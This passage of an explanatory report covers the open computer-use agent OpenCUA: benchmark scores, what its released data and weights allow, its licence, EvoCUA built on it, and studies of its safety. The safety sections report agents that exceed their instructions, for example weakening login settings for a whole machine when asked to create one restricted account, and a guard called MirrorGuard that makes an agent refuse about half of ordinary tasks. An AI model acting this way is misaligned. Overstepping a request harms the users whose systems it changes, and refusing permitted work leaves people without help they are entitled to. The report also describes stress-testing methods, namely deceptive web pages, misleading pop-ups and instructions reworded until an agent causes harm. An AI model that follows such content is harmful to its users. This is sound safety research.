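Meituan's EvoCUA has since overtaken OpenCUA among open models, and closed models are much further ahead. In a mid-2026 comparison, R&D World (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified. By August, an agent from the Chinese company Intelligence Indeed led the official results at 90.2%, according to Yutori. Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of the tasks contain serious errors, so the benchmark has little room left to separate the best agents.

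One response has been to examine how agents reach the result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether an agent meets them. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

XLANG Lab's own response was OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, which has 108 much longer tasks. One is to fill in a student visa application form. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, and agents may take up to 500 steps. According to Epoch AI, each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and there are two ways to score them. Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, so an agent can do well on it while finishing few tasks.

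At the benchmark's release, the best full completion was 20.6%, by Claude Opus 4.8. Steel.dev, which collects results from several sources, listed these scores in late November 2026:

| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
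| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular, its developer and a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's authors |

The highest figure, 41.7%, isn't directly comparable with the others because of Anthropic's changes. Without it, the best full-completion score is 32.0%. Sai passes more checkpoints than Muse Spark but finishes fewer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a partial score of 72.6% on a subset of the tasks, with no full-completion figure listed.

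Extra steps can help more on these tasks than they helped OpenCUA on the original OSWorld. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's partial score rises from 20.3% with 150 steps to 49.1% with 500, although GPT-5.5 gains less than three points. Some of the failures also occurred with OpenCUA. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* describes agents that lose track of a changing situation, repeat earlier work and follow outdated plans.

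Neither Steel.dev nor Yutori lists an OpenCUA model on OSWorld 2.0. OSWorld 2.0 tasks require about 318 tool calls on average, while OpenCUA-32B's successful runs on the original OSWorld averaged fewer than 12 steps.

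## What the open release allows, and how safe the models are

OpenCUA has fallen behind on benchmarks, so its value to researchers now depends mostly on what they can do with its data, code and weights. Researchers can study, run and retrain the models, but they can't reproduce the main ones exactly.

### What an outsider can reproduce

Wang and colleagues count 41,428 trajectories behind OpenCUA-7B and OpenCUA-32B, and they released 22,625. (The training settings they list add up to only about 38,000, a difference they don't explain.) Nearly all of the missing recordings come from one operating system:

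| System | Recordings used | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 12,431 | About 12,000 |
| macOS | 5,200 | About 5,000 |
| Ubuntu | 23,797 | About 5,000 |

Moonshot AI made the Ubuntu recordings and kept almost 19,000 of them private. A group that followed the same method with only the public data would probably score lower on the OSWorld benchmark, which runs on Ubuntu.

The release also omits Moonshot's general data, which made up about 120 billion tokens of OpenCUA-7B's training, so another group would have to put together a substitute. The omission may not hurt performance much, since leaving out the general text made only a small difference in the team's own test. The grounding data is easier to replace because some of it came from the existing datasets ShowUI and UGround.

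OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B, which the team used for many experiments, is the most realistic model to rebuild. The team trained it on 27,804 trajectories, at most 81% of which could come from the public dataset. Its main training run took about 45 hours on 96 A100 processors, or roughly 4,300 processor-hours, while OpenCUA-7B needed almost six times as many processor-hours.

Starting from the finished weights is much easier. According to Wang and colleagues' repository page, OpenCUA-7B runs on one graphics processor and OpenCUA-32B on four. At first the models worked only with a general-purpose software library. In November 2025 a volunteer added OpenCUA-7B to vLLM, a popular program for running language models quickly, and in January 2026 engineers from the Chinese delivery company Meituan completed vLLM support for all three main models. Another volunteer, Sujit Vasanth, made a compressed version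 of OpenCUA-7B that needs less memory.

Some open models are less practical to run. *Qwen-CUA*, another open model from XLANG Lab, has about 807 GB of weights, and the lab's instructions assume eight high-memory processors, so few people own a machine that can run it.

### What the licence permits

On the official model card for OpenCUA-32B, Wang and colleagues allow research, educational and commercial use of the models, dataset, tools and code under the MIT licence. They prohibit illegal, unethical or harmful uses, ask users to respect the privacy of anyone who appears in the data, and disclaim responsibility for any resulting harm.

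FriendliAI, a service for running AI models, hosts a different version of the model card. It gives the same MIT licence but describes the models as intended for research and education only. A company that wants to use OpenCUA commercially should therefore check the current card for the particular model.

It is unclear how much legal force the list of prohibited uses has, because the MIT licence doesn't restrict what people do with the software. No technical measure enforces the list either, and once someone has copied the weights, the developers can't see what that person does with them.

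### What others built

The most successful project to build on OpenCUA is Meituan's EvoCUA. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoCUA* that training on a fixed set of recordings brings diminishing returns because the model never sees the consequences of its own actions, so they let it practise instead.

Practice requires tasks whose success can be checked reliably. A language model writes each task and a small program that checks the result, much as OSWorld's scripts do. The system runs the program on a virtual machine and sends any errors back to the language model to fix. It then removes tasks that are too similar to those in the benchmark. This produced tens of thousands of tasks.

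Training starts with only about 1,000 example trajectories, which teach the model the available actions and a consistent way of reasoning. The model then attempts the generated tasks many times. A second model removes unnecessary steps from the successful attempts, and the first model is trained on what remains. It makes more attempts at tasks it solves only some of the time, because it has the most to learn from those.

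The next stage compares a failed attempt with a successful one and finds the first step where the model chose a different action on an equivalent screen. Training then makes the better action more likely and the worse one less likely. It does the same for the step after the mistake, where the better response is to notice the unexpected screen and plan a repair. EvoCUA therefore trains on the model's own mistakes, whereas OpenCUA learned to recover from mistakes that human annotators happened to make.

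EvoCUA-32B solved 56.7% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified with a budget of 50 steps. OpenCUA-72B, which is more than twice as large, solved 45.0% with 100 steps. Much of EvoCUA's lead comes from a better base model. EvoCUA-32B started from Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, which already solved 41.0% of the tasks, while OpenCUA-72B's base model solved only 5.0%.

Xue and colleagues also applied their method to OpenCUA's own weights, in all three main sizes. This gives a fairer picture of what practice adds to imitation. For OpenCUA-72B, they report these gains:

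| Stage | Added points |
|---|---|
| Example trajectories | 2.1 |
| Successful attempts | 3.7 |
| Corrected failures | 3.0 |
| A further round of both | 1.8 |

The total is 10.7 points. OpenCUA also contributed to EvoCUA as one of the models that Xue and colleagues say they used to generate the early example trajectories.

Few groups could repeat this work, even with open weights. The project ran over a thousand experiments, which used more than a million processor-hours in total, about 40 times the processor-hours used for training OpenCUA-7B. Its infrastructure can run more than 100,000 virtual machines at once.

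ScaleCUA, another open project, collected its data using both automated agents and human experts. In the comparison by Xue and colleagues, ScaleCUA-32B solves 17.7% of OSWorld-Verified tasks with a 50-step limit, about half as many as OpenCUA-32B solves with the same limit.

*OpenGCUA* (October 2026) questions a more basic design choice, arguing that agents should write code as well as operate the screen. OpenCUA can type commands into a terminal window, but it has no action for running a script. Its training recordings probably don't teach much scripting either, because annotators didn't always know the most efficient method. This could be a real handicap on OSWorld, where a script can replace much of the clicking in many tasks.

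### Harm from harmless instructions

Wang and colleagues present openness as a way to study the risks of computer-use agents. They report no safety tests of their own, so the evidence about how the models behave comes from other groups. Xinyuan Wang did comment on robustness to VentureBeat, but that remark was about the handling of sensitive data.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-Blind, a benchmark of 300 tasks whose instructions all sound harmless. In 159 of them, the danger is already on the screen, such as a fake website that collects passwords or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, the screen looks normal but carrying out the instruction causes harm. For example, the agent may be asked to forward a document that contains confidential login details.

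An agent fails only if it causes a harmful outcome, so opening a fake website doesn't count as a failure unless the agent enters personal information. GPT-4o judges most of the tasks, using human-written notes on what would count as harm in each one. Its verdicts closely matched those of human experts in a check on two of the agents.

The table gives the attack success rate for each group of tasks.

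| Agent | Danger on the screen | Harm from the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-7B | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 62.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 54.7% | 40.4% |

Ding and colleagues say that the open models never explicitly refused a task. OpenCUA-72B's rate in the last column is slightly lower, but on the tasks where it did less harm, it tended to get confused partway through rather than act cautiously, and the same problems make it fail at ordinary tasks.

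The lack of refusals is not surprising given how the team trained OpenCUA. The recordings show people completing tasks they chose themselves, so they probably contain very few examples of someone stopping because a task looked dangerous. Wang and colleagues also don't mention training the models to refuse.

These percentages need some care, because each agent attempts every task three times and a single harmful run counts as a failure. Suppose an agent causes harm in 80% of its runs, independently each time. Its score under this rule would be:

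$$1 - (1 - 0.8)^3 = 0.992$$

A score of 99% could therefore come from an agent that avoids harm in one run out of five. The rule also raises Claude's scores. Claude 4.5 Opus failed 144 tasks (48.0%) at least once, but failed 89 in all three runs. It failed the other 55 once or twice, so its average failure rate per run is between 36% and 42%.

The comparison between open and closed models is also slightly uneven. The open models had 20 steps per task, while the Claude models were limited to 15 to save money, so Claude had fewer steps in which to reach a harmful outcome. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, since Claude sometimes refuses and the open models don't.

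Some of the tasks are also debatable. In one kind of task, Claude 4.5 Opus recognised that a website was for gambling and still wrote the strategy guide the user wanted. OS-Blind counts this as a failure, though some people would say the agent only did a legal job for an adult.

Even with these caveats, OpenCUA did badly, but the closed models were not safe either. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 73.0% of the tasks. When it refused, it almost always did so at the first step, and it usually missed dangers that appeared later.

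### Harm from unclear instructions

A second study, *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives a less one-sided result. It looked for cases where the agent causes damage because it misunderstands what the user wants, even though nobody is trying to trick it. In one example, a user asks for a new account with limited access, and the agent weakens the login settings for the whole machine.

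The AutoElicit system starts with an ordinary OSWorld task. A language model rewords the instruction slightly, as a real user might, and an agent tries the task. If the agent causes no harm, the language model uses the run to reword the instruction again, up to ten times. Other models check that each version remains realistic and has a safe interpretation.

The researchers found 117 instructions that led Claude 4.5 Haiku or Claude 4.5 Opus to do something harmful, and confirmed them by hand. They then gave the same instructions to seven other agents, three times each, and again counted any harmful run.

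| Agent | Instructions that led to harm |
|---|---|
| OpenCUA-72B | 53.8% |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 48.7% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 47.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 43.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 41.0% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 37.6% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 35.0% |

OpenCUA is in the same range as the closed agents here, with only three instructions separating OpenCUA-32B and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The results may differ so much from OS-Blind partly because refusing is of little use in these tasks. The user's request is legitimate, and the agent needs to carry it out without changing or deleting more than necessary.

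The instructions were selected because they worked on two Claude models, so they may miss weaknesses specific to OpenCUA. When Jones and colleagues tailored the wording to Claude 4.5 Opus, their automatic evaluator found harmful behavior for about 86% of the starting instructions. OpenCUA might also do worse against instructions tailored to it.

EvoCUA had the lowest rates, which Jones and colleagues take as a sign that open agents have become safer as well as more capable. It is unclear why EvoCUA improved, since its published training method focuses on completing tasks. On OS-Blind, where an agent has to recognise danger, EvoCUA did almost as badly as OpenCUA.

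### Defences around the model

Developers can add protection to an open agent without retraining it. The simplest method is a written instruction to check for danger and refuse harmful actions. Ding and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks that Claude 4.5 Opus had failed in every run. Opus's failure rate fell from 100% to 50%, but UI-TARS-1.5-7B's fell only from 96% to 90%, and EvoCUA-8B's stayed at 100%.

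A stronger defence, MirrorGuard, checks the screen and the agent's written reasoning at every step. When it detects a risk, it rewrites the reasoning so that the agent refuses. On the same 50 tasks, it reduced EvoCUA-8B's failure rate to 24% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B's to 70%.

With MirrorGuard, EvoCUA-8B also refused 17 of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks. If it would normally have solved those tasks as often as the others, it would lose almost half of its successes. The sample is small, but few people would accept an agent that refuses so many normal requests.

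Ding and colleagues didn't test either defence on OpenCUA. MirrorGuard could in principle work with it, because OpenCUA also writes out its reasoning before it acts. How well it worked would depend on whether that reasoning guides the action, which OpenCUA's training doesn't guarantee.

The software around a model can also make it less safe. Ding and colleagues put Claude 4.5 Sonnet into a framework where GPT-5 splits each task into parts and Sonnet carries them out. The attack success rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7%. Sonnet no longer saw the whole request, and each part looked harmless on its own.

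### The case for and against open weights

The two safety studies partly support Wang and colleagues' argument for openness, because outside researchers could run OpenCUA on their own machines and publish unflattering results without the developers' permission. They can also rerun the tests on the same model years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model.

However, finding unsafe behavior doesn't always require open weights. Both studies also tested closed agents, and AutoElicit only needs to give an agent instructions and watch what it does. The main advantage of open weights is that researchers can look for causes and test remedies. MirrorGuard is one such remedy, and Ding and colleagues couldn't use it on Claude because they had no access to the model's raw reasoning. Neither study retrained OpenCUA or searched its public recordings for causes.

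The main argument against open release is that the developer can't undo it. If someone finds a serious problem in a closed agent, the company can add a filter, block an account or shut the agent down. XLANG Lab can publish a safer version of OpenCUA, but it can't recall existing copies or make people update them. Anyone who runs a copy can also switch off a defence such as MirrorGuard.

Even OpenCUA-72B fails more than half of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, so for now it would be an unreliable tool for someone who wanted to cause harm. An agent that doesn't refuse dangerous tasks in OS-Blind might not refuse a criminal either, but the safety studies don't measure this risk directly because they focus on users with innocent intentions.

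People can also improve open models after their release. Meituan published EvoCUA about three months after OpenCUA-72B came out, and EvoCUA's training method added more than ten points to OpenCUA-72B's score. Anyone assessing the risk of releasing a model's weights therefore has to consider what others could later train it to do.
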